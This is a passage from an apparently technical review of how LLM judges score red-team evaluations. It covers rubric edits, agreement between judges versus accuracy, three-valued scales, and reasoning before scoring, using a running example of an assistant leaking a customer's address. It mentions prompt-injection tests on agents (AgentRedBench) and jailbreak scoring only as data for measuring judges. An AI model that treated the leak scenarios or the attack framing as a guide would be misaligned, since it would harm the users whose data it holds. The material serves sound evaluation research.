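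The same rubric edit can raise one judge's agreement with human graders and lower another's. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, added context and three graded examples to rubrics for student essays. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two raters rank the essays in the same order. When the judges scored word choice in one set of essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 0.55 to 0.51.

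### Consistency versus accuracy

Disagreement between judges looks like a way to find, without human labels, the parts of a rubric that need editing. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this in October 2026. They split rubrics into clauses, had five judges apply each clause to a development set, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

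The researchers preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses, measures and tests in a version-controlled protocol before any evaluation began. They didn't use an external registry, but they list their later changes to the plan. They counted an increase in Krippendorff's alpha, their measure of agreement between judges, as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its 95% interval excluded zero. The three datasets were SummEval (news summaries), HealthBench (medical conversations) and USR (replies in conversations), all of which already had human labels.

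| Dataset | Change in agreement between judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

Only the increase in agreement between judges on SummEval met the criterion, and it brought the judges no closer to the experts. The increase came from targeting the contested clauses, since rewriting the control clauses hardly changed agreement between judges. The fall on HealthBench was not significant after correction for nine comparisons. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly higher after the control edits than after the targeted ones, though chance could explain each difference.

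Han and Kim suggest that someone editing a rubric without human labels can't know which reading of a clause people had in mind. Suppose five judges disagree about whether revealing a shop customer's previous address counts as a leak, and the editor adds that any address linked to the customer counts. The judges now agree, but if the shop's staff meant only the current address, the judges that were right before are now wrong too.

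The study doesn't rule out a small improvement in accuracy, and its other two datasets were weaker tests. For example, the HealthBench edits affected only 15% of the items. Three of the five judges were Claude models, like the editor, so they may have found its wording unusually easy to agree on.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026) covers privacy decisions by AI agents. Its LLM judges agreed more with each other and with the researchers' own labels when they saw people's annotations of another response to the same prompt.

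The difference between consistency and accuracy is easiest to see in a simple model of a judge's score:

score = t + b + e

A judge's score differs from the score people would give by b + e, where b is the error that all the judges share on a response and e is the judge's own error, which averages zero across judges. The variance between judges is only Var(e), whereas the expected squared error is b² + Var(e). Suppose a rubric edit cuts the standard deviation of e from 0.2 to 0.05 but raises b from 0.1 to 0.3. The variance between judges falls by 94%, from 0.04 to 0.0025, but the expected squared error rises from 0.05 to 0.0925.

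A study that reports only lower variance between judges therefore hasn't shown that they became more accurate. This includes GuidedEval's variance result, so the evidence for its accuracy has to come from the separate comparison with expert labels. Disagreement does set a minimum error rate. If two judges give different yes-or-no verdicts on 20% of responses, one of them must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Removing the disagreement lowers that minimum to zero, but the actual error rate can stay the same or rise.

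In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured the error that judges share by comparing five judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. On whether the language was acceptable, ratings had an average correlation of 0.356 between judges and 0.357 between people, but only 0.207 between a judge and a person, so the judges were consistently measuring something rather different from the people. On whether an answer met checkable requirements of the task, the correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, close to the 0.474 between people. Averaging more judges didn't help much on the subjective questions, because the shared error remained in the average.

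### Whether verdicts follow from the criteria

A judge can also read a rubric correctly and then give a verdict that contradicts that reading. While preparing their study, Han and Kim tested a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it does *not* ask for more context. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged a response made up entirely of questions asking for more context, its explanation correctly identified the questions as a failure, but it still marked the criterion as met.

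Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, developed a measure of this problem that they call schematic adherence. Their judges compared pairs of chatbot answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers predicted the overall verdict o from the five criterion scores f:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + … + β₅f₅ + error

A second version of the model adds squared terms and interactions. Adherence is R², the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the better of the two models explains. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini, 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 90.5% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.

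Some of the unexplained share reflects reasonable judgment. The instructions told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the subject, so a judge might reasonably give style more weight in a poem than in a proof. With a single set of weights for all questions, that difference would appear as unexplained variation. But different weights are unlikely to account for 90% of it.

The researchers also asked whether the judges could tell the criteria apart. One of their measures, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, compares correlations between different criteria with correlations within each criterion:

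HTMT = r(between i and j) / √(r(within i) × r(within j))

A ratio near 1 means that scores for criteria i and j are practically interchangeable. Across the four judges, most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93. Some overlap is natural, since models that answer correctly often also answer completely. But correctness and conciseness should be less correlated than that, and a judge that scored all five criteria from one general impression would produce the same pattern.

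The points in the address rubric partly overlap by design. The judge can mark point 3, the link to the customer, as present only if it has already found the street or the house number. A correlation between the points therefore wouldn't prove that the judge was confusing them. A better test would use responses that separate the points, such as one that lists every street in Ashford without mentioning the customer. The judge should mark the street as present and the link as absent.

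### Testing a rubric as a measuring instrument

Roy and colleagues combine several such tests into an audit of the rubric, with the judge model held fixed. It covers four properties:

- Structure: each criterion should cover one behaviour, contain no contradictions, be answerable from the evaluation record, have concrete conditions for high and low scores, and have clear limits.
- Reliability: different judges should agree, repeated runs should give the same verdict, and paraphrases of the rubric should rank responses similarly.
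- Fit with human preferences: the rubric should help the judge predict which responses people prefer.
- Robustness: responses that violate a criterion's purpose shouldn't get high scores on it.

An audit of six ways of producing general rubrics found that none was best on every property. Measuring agreement between judges can't replace the rest of the audit. On one dataset, rubrics from two of the methods gave almost the same agreement, with alphas of 0.805 and 0.811, but 68.7% of the test responses for the first method's rubrics got a high score while violating the criterion's purpose, compared with 29.5% for the second. These rates are approximate because a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the violations the checking model identified.

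Improving one property of a rubric can worsen another. When Roy and colleagues kept only the criteria that best matched human preferences, judges' accuracy in predicting those preferences rose from 65.0% to 68.6%, but the rubric's structure score fell from 4.21 to 3.83 out of 5. Its stability under paraphrase also declined. On Qwen3-32B, the smallest judge, the new rubric did worse than no rubric.

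The audit needs two changes before anyone uses it for red teaming. Roy and colleagues exclude rubrics for safety rules that should override people's preferences, so a test of agreement with attack-success labels would have to replace the preference test. The audit also favours rubrics that apply to many different prompts, which a bespoke rubric doesn't need to do. The tests of structure, reruns and paraphrases work for either kind of rubric.

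### What carries over to bespoke rubrics

The largest effects in this research come from pairwise comparisons under general rubrics. A judge choosing between two acceptable responses can switch after a small shift in priorities, as in the question about cheating. A judge checking one response for a street name has fewer priorities to weigh and no second response to compare it with. A loss of 27.9 points therefore seems unlikely for the address objective, though nobody has run that experiment.

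The underlying problem carries over, because a validation set can only reveal mistakes on the kinds of response it contains. Bespoke rubrics may make this worse by dividing the human labels among many objectives. With 200 objectives and 20 labelled responses for each, people have to label 4,000 responses. An edit that makes the verdict wrong on one response in 20 would still go unnoticed on a given objective 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), and more often if the affected responses come from an attack that the set doesn't include.

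Weng and colleagues' results are closer to red-team judging because their judges gave a verdict on one transcript at a time, but those judges used general policies. Moving the exceptions disrupted Claude Haiku's and DeepSeek's verdicts more than any other rewrite. Bespoke rubrics that attach exemptions to each item, as Li and colleagues' do, could have the same weakness, while a plain list of facts gives the judge less to misread.

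The adherence problem that Feuer and colleagues describe mostly disappears when software calculates the score from the judge's answers, as in GuidedEval, because the judge gives no separate overall verdict. One general impression can still influence every answer. Any rubric can leave a gap between consistency and accuracy, but Mukherjee and colleagues' results suggest it will be smaller for an address than for something like subtle propaganda.

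Editing one bespoke rubric affects only one objective, which limits any error the edit introduces but also makes it harder to notice in the average success rate. If the success rate on one of 100 objectives jumps by 50 percentage points, the average rises by only half a point. Editing the instructions that all the rubrics share can affect every objective.

### Checks before comparing old and new scores

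No study has tested a complete procedure for approving rubric edits, but the evidence supports these checks:

1. Decide whether the edit is meant to change what counts as success. If it is, the old and new rates measure different things, and only rescoring the old transcripts makes them comparable. If it isn't, have people who didn't write the edit confirm that the scope, exceptions and threshold are the same.
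2. Run the old rubric at least twice on the same saved transcripts, then run the new one. Only changes beyond the rerun noise count as an effect of the edit.
3. Count the changes in each direction, separately for each attack, target and objective. If 30 verdicts out of 1,000 change to "success" and 30 change to "failure", the overall rate stays the same. But if the first 30 all come from one attack with 200 transcripts, that attack's rate can rise by 15 points.
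4. Have people label the transcripts on which the two rubrics disagree, without seeing either verdict. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) used a similar check on three versions of a harmfulness rubric, which agreed on 545 of 624 responses. One of the researchers had labelled all 624 without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team examined the other 79 separately.
5. Include transcripts from at least one attack and one target that nobody used while editing. Add a few pairs of responses that differ only in a detail that should change the verdict, such as the house number.
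6. Repeat the checks for every judge model that will use the rubric.

For yes-or-no verdicts, the fourth check is enough to show which rubric is more accurate. Where the rubrics agree, they are both right or both wrong, so

accuracy(new) − accuracy(old) = (disputes the new rubric gets right − disputes the old rubric gets right) / all transcripts

If the two rubrics give different verdicts on 50 of 1,000 transcripts and the new one is right on 32 of them, its accuracy is 1.4 percentage points higher than the old one's. A split of 32 to 18 is about two standard deviations from even, so it is only moderate evidence that the edit helped. Estimating either rubric's overall accuracy also requires human labels for a random sample of the transcripts on which the verdicts match.

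## Scoring with three values instead of a fine scale

A rubric tells the judge what to look for, but the scale determines which verdicts it can give. Take the reply that refuses to share the address and then mentions that the driver left the parcel next door, at 14 Mill Lane. On a scale from 0 to 10, one judge might give it a 4 and another a 6, and no written rule would settle which is right. With only three values, the evaluator can write the rules down:

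| Score | What the response gives the stranger |
|---|---|
| 0 | Neither the customer's current street nor the house number |
| 0.5 | One of the two |
| 1 | Both |

The reply scores 0.5, because it reveals the street but only the neighbour's house number.

The usual argument for coarse scores is that judges can't reliably tell adjacent points on a fine scale apart, so the differences between those scores are mostly noise. People can also define each level of a short scale in words. This is hard with ten levels, which would need nine meaningful boundaries between withholding an address and giving it.

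Judges' scores contain a lot of noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of model judges in general, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored responses to 29 questions in 50 repeated trials. Differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance. The other 44.7% was random variation in the scores for the same question, so the typical random error was about 90% as large as the typical real difference between questions.

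That share depends on how much the responses differ. A set of red-team responses that mixes plain refusals with full leaks would vary more, so noise would matter less. Unlike drift, random noise also largely averages out over a thousand responses. Noise is a good reason not to read much into the difference between a 6 and a 7 for one response, but it isn't evidence that a coarse scale would keep the success rate steady.

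### When every estimate rises by 0.1

A simple calculation shows when coarse scores help. Suppose the judge estimates, from 0 to 1, how far each response achieves the objective, then converts the estimate to one of K equally spaced scores. With three scores, an estimate below 1/3 becomes 0, one above 2/3 becomes 1, and anything between becomes 0.5. A real judge may not form such an estimate, but this model still shows how rounding affects scores.

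Now suppose that a provider updates the judge and every estimate rises by 0.1. A response's score changes only if its estimate crosses a cut between two levels, so

rise in the mean score = sum over all cuts of (share of responses that cross the cut × step between the two levels)

A scale with K levels has K − 1 cuts, and each step is 1/(K − 1). If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 10% of the responses cross each cut, and the mean rises by (K − 1) × 0.1 × 1/(K − 1) = 0.1, whatever the number of levels. Fewer scores change on a three-valued scale than on a fine one, but each changes by more.

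The result is different when the estimates are bunched together:

| Estimates before the shift | Rise with two levels | Rise with three levels | Rise without rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| Half at 0.1, half at 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| All at 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 80% at 0.1, 15% at 0.45, 5% at 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |

Coarse scores help only when few responses lie near a cut between score values. Suppose every estimate drifts upward by 0.1. If half the estimates start at 0.1 and half at 0.8, none crosses a cut, and the mean three-valued score stays the same. If they all start at 0.30, they all cross the cut at 1/3, and the mean score rises by 0.5, five times the original shift.

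Random noise makes both effects less extreme. If each estimate also has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the three-valued mean rises by about 0.04 in the second row of the table and by about 0.19 in the third. The coarse scale still does better than the fine one in the good case and worse in the bad one.

How many responses fall near a boundary between two scores depends partly on the attack. Plain requests mostly produce clear refusals, with an occasional full answer. An attack that tends to produce hints and half-answers puts many more responses near a boundary, so the same judge with the same scale could look stable on plain requests and unstable on that attack.

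Defining each score in words can help by placing the boundaries between scores where few responses fall. For example, most replies about an address clearly either contain the street or don't. "It's number 12 or 14, Mill Lane" is a borderline case between 0.5 and 1, but such replies are unusual, and the evaluator can add a rule for them. A level called "somewhat helpful to the stranger" lacks this advantage because each judge has to decide where it begins.

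A three-value scale filters out real rises of 0.1 as well as false ones. If a new attack gets the assistant to reveal the customer's town and district instead of only the town, the score stays at 0. That is fine if the objective is to get the street address, but it would hide gradual progress towards a leak.

### How many levels a judge uses

The best-known evidence that LLM judges can't use a fine scale is rather old. *ELITR-Bench* (Thonet, Rozen and Besacier, 2024) tested how well models answer questions about transcripts of long meetings. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, using a rubric that described every level. To check GPT-4's scores, one of the researchers scored 390 answers from three models with the same rubric. The team then grouped the answers by the researcher's score and compared GPT-4's average score across the ten groups.

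GPT-4's average scores fell into three groups, corresponding to the researcher's scores of 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Within each group, GPT-4 hardly distinguished answers that the researcher had scored differently, even though their scores correlated strongly overall (0.82). Thonet and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could distinguish only three levels of quality, and questioned the common use of 5-point and 10-point scales.

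People recruited online seemed to do better because their scores rose more steadily with the researcher's, but each score was an average over ten people. The average would have risen smoothly even if each person had recognised only three levels, as long as they drew the boundaries in slightly different places. It would have been fairer to compare the researcher with individual raters, or with an average over ten different judges.

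A judge that can distinguish three levels may not distinguish the three that the evaluator wants. GPT-4 treated an answer that the researcher gave a 6 much like one that deserved a 10. A three-valued score based on GPT-4's groups would give full marks to answers a person considered only slightly better than average, and in a red-team evaluation it would count many partial leaks as complete ones.

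GPT-4's leniency also varied with the model it was scoring. Its average score was 0.40 points above the researcher's for answers from GPT-4 and 1.02 points above for answers from LongAlpaca-7B, the weakest of the three models. This calibration drift between targets made the weak model look closer to the strong one than it was. Scoring with three values wouldn't necessarily remove the drift, because the result would depend on how many of LongAlpaca-7B's answers lay near a cutoff between two values.

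*Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) cites this result as its reason for using scores of 0, 1 and 2. It defined each level in words and added guidance for each type of question. An LLM judge and a human rater then scored the same answers to 32 questions under identical instructions. Both ranked the same system first, but the judge gave it an average of 0.75 and the rater gave it 1.03. On six questions about the reasons for a decision, the averages were 0.33 and 1.00. The judge and the rater therefore applied different standards even with three well-defined levels, though with one rater and so few questions, the rater may have been the unusual one.

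### When the rubric limits the scale

A judge that uses only a few points on a scale may lack sufficient instructions rather than ability. Huang and colleagues compared the scores that GuidedEval and two systems with general rubrics, PAIR and StrongREJECT, gave to the same jailbreak responses. PAIR's scores out of ten and StrongREJECT's combined ratings clustered near the two ends of their scales. GuidedEval, which counts the listed points that a response contains, used the whole range.

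They measured this with Shannon entropy, where pᵢ is the share of responses that get score i and k is the number of possible scores:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

normalised entropy = H / log₂ k

Normalised entropy is 0 if every response gets the same score and 1 if all the scores are equally common. Huang and colleagues left out scores of zero, so the many refusals don't affect it. The last column below gives 2 to the power H, the number of equally common scores that would have the same entropy.

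| Scoring system | Normalised entropy | Equivalent number of equally common scores |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| GuidedEval | 0.92 | 9.9 |

Huang and colleagues say that general rubrics turn a graded scale into a binary one. This is a fair description of PAIR but less accurate for StrongREJECT. The comparison suggests that the rubric can limit a scale, because a request for a score out of ten doesn't define a 4 the way a list of points does.

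However, GuidedEval's high figure comes partly from its rubrics having different lengths. They list between one and six points, so a score can be any of twelve non-zero fractions, from 1/6 to 1. A response that matches one point scores 1/2 under a rubric with two points and 1/5 under a rubric with five, so the scores would spread out even if every response that leaked anything matched exactly one point. A single question with four points has only four possible non-zero scores.

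High entropy isn't evidence of accuracy either. A judge that picked scores at random would have a normalised entropy close to 1, while a perfect judge would have low entropy if the attacks either failed or succeeded completely.

GuidedEval is also consistent with the argument for coarse scores, because the judge only answers yes or no and software adds up the answers. Evaluators can get a fine score without asking the judge to tell a 6 from a 7, provided the objective divides into checkable points.

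### Changing the numbers without changing the levels

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that LLM judges agree best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Twelve graduate students and six judge models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the judges' scores and the average human score. The first four rows use the average of all six judges.

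| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Toxic statements | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Answers to open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| GPT-4o as the only judge | 0.816 | 0.760 | 0.810 |
| Mistral 7B as the only judge | 0.596 | 0.592 | 0.643 |

The raters could use fractions on every scale, so a judge could give 3.7 out of 5, which is as precise as 74 out of 100. The experiment tested how the range of numbers affects agreement. It doesn't support coarse scores, because it didn't test how many levels a judge can tell apart.

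Even as a test of range, the results don't consistently favour short scales. The 0–100 scale came close to 0–5 overall, when it should have done worst if finer scales were worse. The best scale also varied with the task and the judge. The human raters contributed to the dip at 0–10 too, since agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on 0–5 to 0.836 on 0–10, while agreement among the six female raters stayed the same. With 25 items per task and no confidence intervals, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

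Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether each judge agreed with itself across the three scales, which is more useful for red teaming projects that change scale partway through. After they converted the scores to a common range, the average intraclass correlation was 0.949 for toxic statements but only 0.740 for answers to open-ended questions. An evaluator who moves from a ten-point scale to a three-valued one therefore can't simply convert the old scores, especially if the objective is hard to check.

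*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varied the number of score levels directly and found that ratings of conversations were modestly more reliable with five points, which gives little support for stopping at three.

### Disagreement about the middle value

A three-valued scale has two boundaries, and judges may find one much harder than the other. In *AgentRedBench*, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested AI agents that read emails, calendars and documents containing text planted by an attacker. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked an attack as a success if it met the criteria written for that scenario, a failure if it had no effect, and partial if it had some effect but lacked a key sign of success, such as the right destination for a message.

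As a check, GPT-5.4 judged 178 of the same transcripts:

| | GPT-5.4: success | GPT-5.4: partial | GPT-5.4: failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku: success | 60 | 3 | 2 |
| Haiku: partial | 2 | 24 | 1 |
| Haiku: failure | 0 | 11 | 75 |

The judges agreed on 89.3% of the attempts, with a kappa of 0.830. Of the 19 disagreements, 17 involved the partial category. Fourteen of the 19 were about whether the attack had done any harm, and 12 of those were between failure and partial. In 11 of the 12, GPT-5.4 chose partial and Haiku chose failure.

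The judges agreed more often on success than on partial success. They agreed on 60 of the 67 attempts that at least one of them called successful (90%), but on only 24 of the 41 that at least one called partial (59%). This makes sense given the definitions. Success depended on a specific sign in the transcript, such as a message sent to a particular address, while "partially executed" required the judge to decide how much of an effect was enough.

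Where the evaluator draws the line between success and failure affects how reliable the result looks. Dingeto and Leeney count partial verdicts as successes in their main results, which gives the judges a kappa of 0.842. If only full successes count, the same table gives a kappa of 0.914.

Whether partial verdicts count also affects which judge looks more lenient. Dingeto and Leeney argue that using Haiku as the judge didn't inflate their success rates, because GPT-5.4 found harm more often (100 attempts against 92). That is true when partial verdicts count, but Haiku reported slightly more full successes (65 against 62). This check had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right about the 11 attempts.

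In *ADVERSA*, a pilot study with a five-point scale, the judges disagreed over less important distinctions. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had three judges score each response in 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. The levels were hard refusal (1), soft refusal (2), partial (3), detailed (4) and full compliance (5), and an attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a 4 or 5. All three judges gave at least a 4 to each of the four successful attacks.

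The judges mostly disagreed over whether to give a 1 or a 2. For example, "I can't share that" is a hard refusal, while "I can't share that, but I can forward a message to the customer" is arguably a soft one. When GPT-5.2 turned down one request, two judges gave the response a 1 and the third gave it a 2 for acknowledging the topic.

Owiredu-Ashley describes this ambiguity as a structural feature of scoring natural language that calibration can't solve. When measuring success, though, the evaluator can avoid it by merging the two levels, since neither gives the attacker anything that would count as a success. Separating them makes sense only for tracking how firmly a model refuses over a conversation, which was one of the pilot's aims.

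The disagreement may have been concentrated there because most responses were refusals. As in the calculation above, a boundary causes disagreement in proportion to the number of responses near it. The pilot contained few partial responses, so it can't show that judges would have handled the boundary between 2 and 3 any better. The judges did differ in how often they gave a 3. The pilot was also small, with one conversation for each pairing of objective and target, and had no human labels.

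An evaluator can make the middle value more reliable by defining it, like the top one, by what the response must contain. "Some progress towards the address" leaves room for the kind of disagreement that Haiku and GPT-5.4 had. "The street or the house number, but not both" names specific details for the judge to look for, and a response that contains neither scores 0 however helpful it sounds.

### Reporting the shares as well as the mean

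If P is the share of partial verdicts and F is the share of full ones, the mean of a three-valued score is

mean = F + 0.5 × P

As with GuidedEval's averages, very different results can have the same mean. In 100 attempts, 20 full leaks give a mean of 0.20, and so do 40 replies that reveal only the street.

The mean can conceal a difference between judges in the same way. These are the shares from the 178 transcripts that both Haiku and GPT-5.4 judged:

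| | Failure | Partial | Success | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 48.3% | 15.2% | 36.5% | 0.441 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43.8% | 21.3% | 34.8% | 0.455 |

The means differ by only 1.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4 gave 41% more partial verdicts than Haiku but slightly fewer full successes, and these differences partly cancel. If the shop had replaced one judge with the other and watched only the mean, it would probably have concluded that nothing had changed. The judges would have differed much more on an attack that produces mostly partial results.

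The value of 0.5 is as arbitrary as the weights in a rubric. If a partial success is worth w, Haiku's total over the 178 attempts is 65 + 27w and GPT-5.4's is 62 + 38w. The totals are equal when w = 3/11, or about 0.27. Below that value Haiku appears more lenient, and above it GPT-5.4 does. Readers can recalculate the result for any weight from the three shares, but not from the mean alone.

The share of verdicts at each score also makes the cause of drift easier to find. If partial verdicts rise as failures fall, that points to the boundary between 0 and 0.5, so the evaluator knows which transcripts to read first. The mean alone would not locate the shift, because it could rise from a change at either boundary.

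### Two values instead of three

A yes-or-no verdict removes the middle category and one of the two boundaries, and it seems to improve agreement with people considerably. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three judges check long research reports against detailed rubrics and mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Nine experts provided the human labels for 303 reports. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, ranged from 0.53 to 0.57 with three categories and rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers merged "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied".

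Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to distinguish better work from worse. But part of the improvement is automatic, because merging two categories erases every disagreement between them and a high score is easier to reach with fewer options. If all categories were equally common, random guessing would have a macro F1 of 0.33 with three categories and 0.50 with two, an increase of 0.17. The observed increase was about 0.19, so the judges' advantage over guessing would have grown by only about 0.02.

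Merging the verdicts did not change the ranking of the three research systems tested. Their scores fell from 0.677, 0.664 and 0.566 to 0.615, 0.597 and 0.487, and the gap between the best and the worst widened slightly. The middle value wasn't needed to rank systems this far apart. It could matter more in red teaming, where revealing half of an address may itself be a reportable failure.

A binary scale can also make a judge look steadier than it is. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much judges' verdicts change when a prompt is reworded. On a five-point scale for coherence, most changes were of a single point. Grouping scores of 4 and 5 together, and all lower scores together, removed 58.6% of the effect, averaged over the judges. The underlying scores were the same, so the judges were still just as sensitive to wording. A binary scale records no change when a judge moves from a confident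 yes to a hesitant one, so the paper warns against placing more trust in binary judges.

The judge's uncertainty matters once the responses change. If rewording makes a judge slightly stricter, it may give the same binary verdicts on plain refusals and full leaks but change many of its verdicts on responses that reveal only the street.

Two values work well when the responses form two clear groups with the cut between them. If there is a third group in the middle, the cut may fall within it. In the last row of the earlier table, 15% of the estimates are at 0.45. A rise of 0.1 moves all of them over a cut at 0.5, and the success rate goes from 5% to 20%. The three-valued scale puts those responses in its middle level both before and after the shift, so its mean doesn't change. The evaluator could protect a binary score from this shift just as well by moving the cut, for example by asking whether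 the response contains both the street and the house number.

Collecting three values is more flexible than collecting two, because an evaluator can merge categories later but can't split one without judging the responses again. Merged verdicts may still differ from those of a judge that only had two options. A judge that can choose "partial" may use it for difficult cases, including some it would have called successes in a yes-or-no format. None of these studies asked the same judge for both kinds of verdict on the same red-team transcripts, so evaluators shouldn't treat success rates from the two formats as interchangeable.

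## Reasoning before the score

The fourth constraint applies to what the judge writes. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, gives the usual view, which is that an explanation helps people trust a judge's result and also makes the result more accurate. Later experiments support this only in part. Much depends on what the judge has to write and whether it comes before the score. People use the word "reasoning" for four different arrangements:

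- **A step-by-step prompt** asks an ordinary model to think aloud before it answers. The judge decides what to discuss.
- **A model trained to reason** works through the problem at length by default, often in text that the user never sees.
- **A fixed output schema** lists fields that the judge must fill in a set order, usually the evidence, the criterion, the verdict and then the score.
- **An explanation after the score** justifies a verdict that the judge has already given.

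Structured reasoning means reasoning that follows the fixed schema. Evaluators can combine the schema with a model trained to reason, but most experiments test only one of the other arrangements, so their results apply imperfectly to the schema.

### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text so far and can't depend on text that comes later. Let x be the prompt with the transcript, s the score and r the reasoning. A judge that scores first produces

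s from p(s | x), then r from p(r | x, s)

The explanation can't affect the score. It does depend on the score, so it will tend to defend it. A judge that reasons first produces

r from p(r | x), then s from p(s | x, r)

When a judge reasons before scoring, anything in the reasoning can change the score. For example, a judge might at first mistake the reply about the parcel left next door, at 14 Mill Lane, for a full leak because it contains a street and a number. If it writes the score first, it will probably give a 1 and then justify it. If it first has to copy out the number and compare it with the customer's record, both the reply's "14" and the record's "12" will be in the text when it chooses the score.

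Putting the reasoning first makes this correction possible but doesn't guarantee it. One score may already be so likely that the model only generates reasoning to support it. With a model trained to reason, the order of the visible fields probably matters less, because the hidden reasoning comes before all of them.

### A schema for the address objective

In the schema below, each verdict of "present" adds 0.5 to the three-valued score for the address.

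| Field, in order | What the judge writes | Entry for the neighbour reply |
|---|---|---|
| Street: evidence | The exact words, or "none" | "next-door neighbour, at 14 Mill Lane" |
| Street: comparison | How the words relate to the customer's record | The customer lives next door, so this gives the customer's street |
| Street: verdict | Present or absent | Present |
| House number: evidence | The exact words, or "none" | "14 Mill Lane" |
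| House number: comparison | How the words relate to the customer's record | 14 is the neighbour's number, and the customer's is 12 |
| House number: verdict | Present or absent | Absent |
| Score | Nothing, because software adds up the verdicts | 0.5 |

Software can catch invented evidence by searching the response for each quotation and rejecting any that isn't there. This check works much better against false positives than against missed leaks, because an entry of "none" leaves nothing to search for. The schema also works poorly for leaks that no single phrase reveals. If the assistant spreads directions to the house over three paragraphs, a judge that has to quote one phrase may write "none". Every extra field also gives the judge another chance to produce output that the software can't read.

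*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on pairs of summaries. The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have won. With the baseline prompt, the judge gave a verdict and then an explanation. A criteria prompt added instructions to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In an evidence-first procedure, the judge wrote notes with quotations, and these were locked before it gave scores and a verdict.

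The researchers gave the summaries false authorship labels, then revealed the true ones. Judges changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time with the baseline prompt, 76% to 82% with the criteria prompt, and 5% to 22% with the evidence-first procedure. The researchers also made one summary longer or more confident in tone, which shifted verdicts towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt, 8 to 14 with the criteria prompt, and at most 2 with the evidence-first procedure.

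The criteria prompt may have failed because of its output format. The paper describes the prompt as requiring notes and scores before the verdict, but the printed version puts the verdict field ahead of the explanation. The judge therefore never had to write anything about the criteria before choosing.

The evidence-first results are less impressive than they look, because those judges called 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs a tie, while the baseline judges almost never did. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that always answered "tie" would look perfectly stable on these tests, and a red-team judge that scored every response 0 would give the same score whatever the tone. Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals and didn't compare the verdicts with human labels.

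### Models trained to reason

The clearest evidence that reasoning improves accuracy comes from models that can either reason first or answer directly, using the same weights. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models in both modes. Each model picked the better of two responses in RewardBench, a benchmark with known right answers, and judged each pair in both orders. The first column of numbers below averages four tasks: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

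| Qwen3 judge | All four tasks, direct → reasoning | Safety, direct → reasoning | Safety, direct with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.9% → 62.0% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B | 67.6% → 77.9% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 84.5% |
| 4B | 79.1% → 89.7% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 95.3% |

Reasoning added about ten points at every model size. For the 4B model, it took 1.8 times as much computation as a direct answer. Adding seven worked examples to the prompt instead took 8.2 times as much and gained only 4.5 points.

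Very little of this gain came from safety. The 4B model improved by 19 points on the reasoning task, where a judge can work through the problem itself, but by only 3.5 points on safety, where the two smaller models hardly improved. A rubric helped much more on safety, adding 11 to 13 points for the larger two models at about 1.25 times the computation. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgments depend on following a specific policy, which a rubric spells out and free reasoning doesn't. They say that the rubric worked best at every size, but it made the smallest model worse, and that model was close to guessing on safety in every format.

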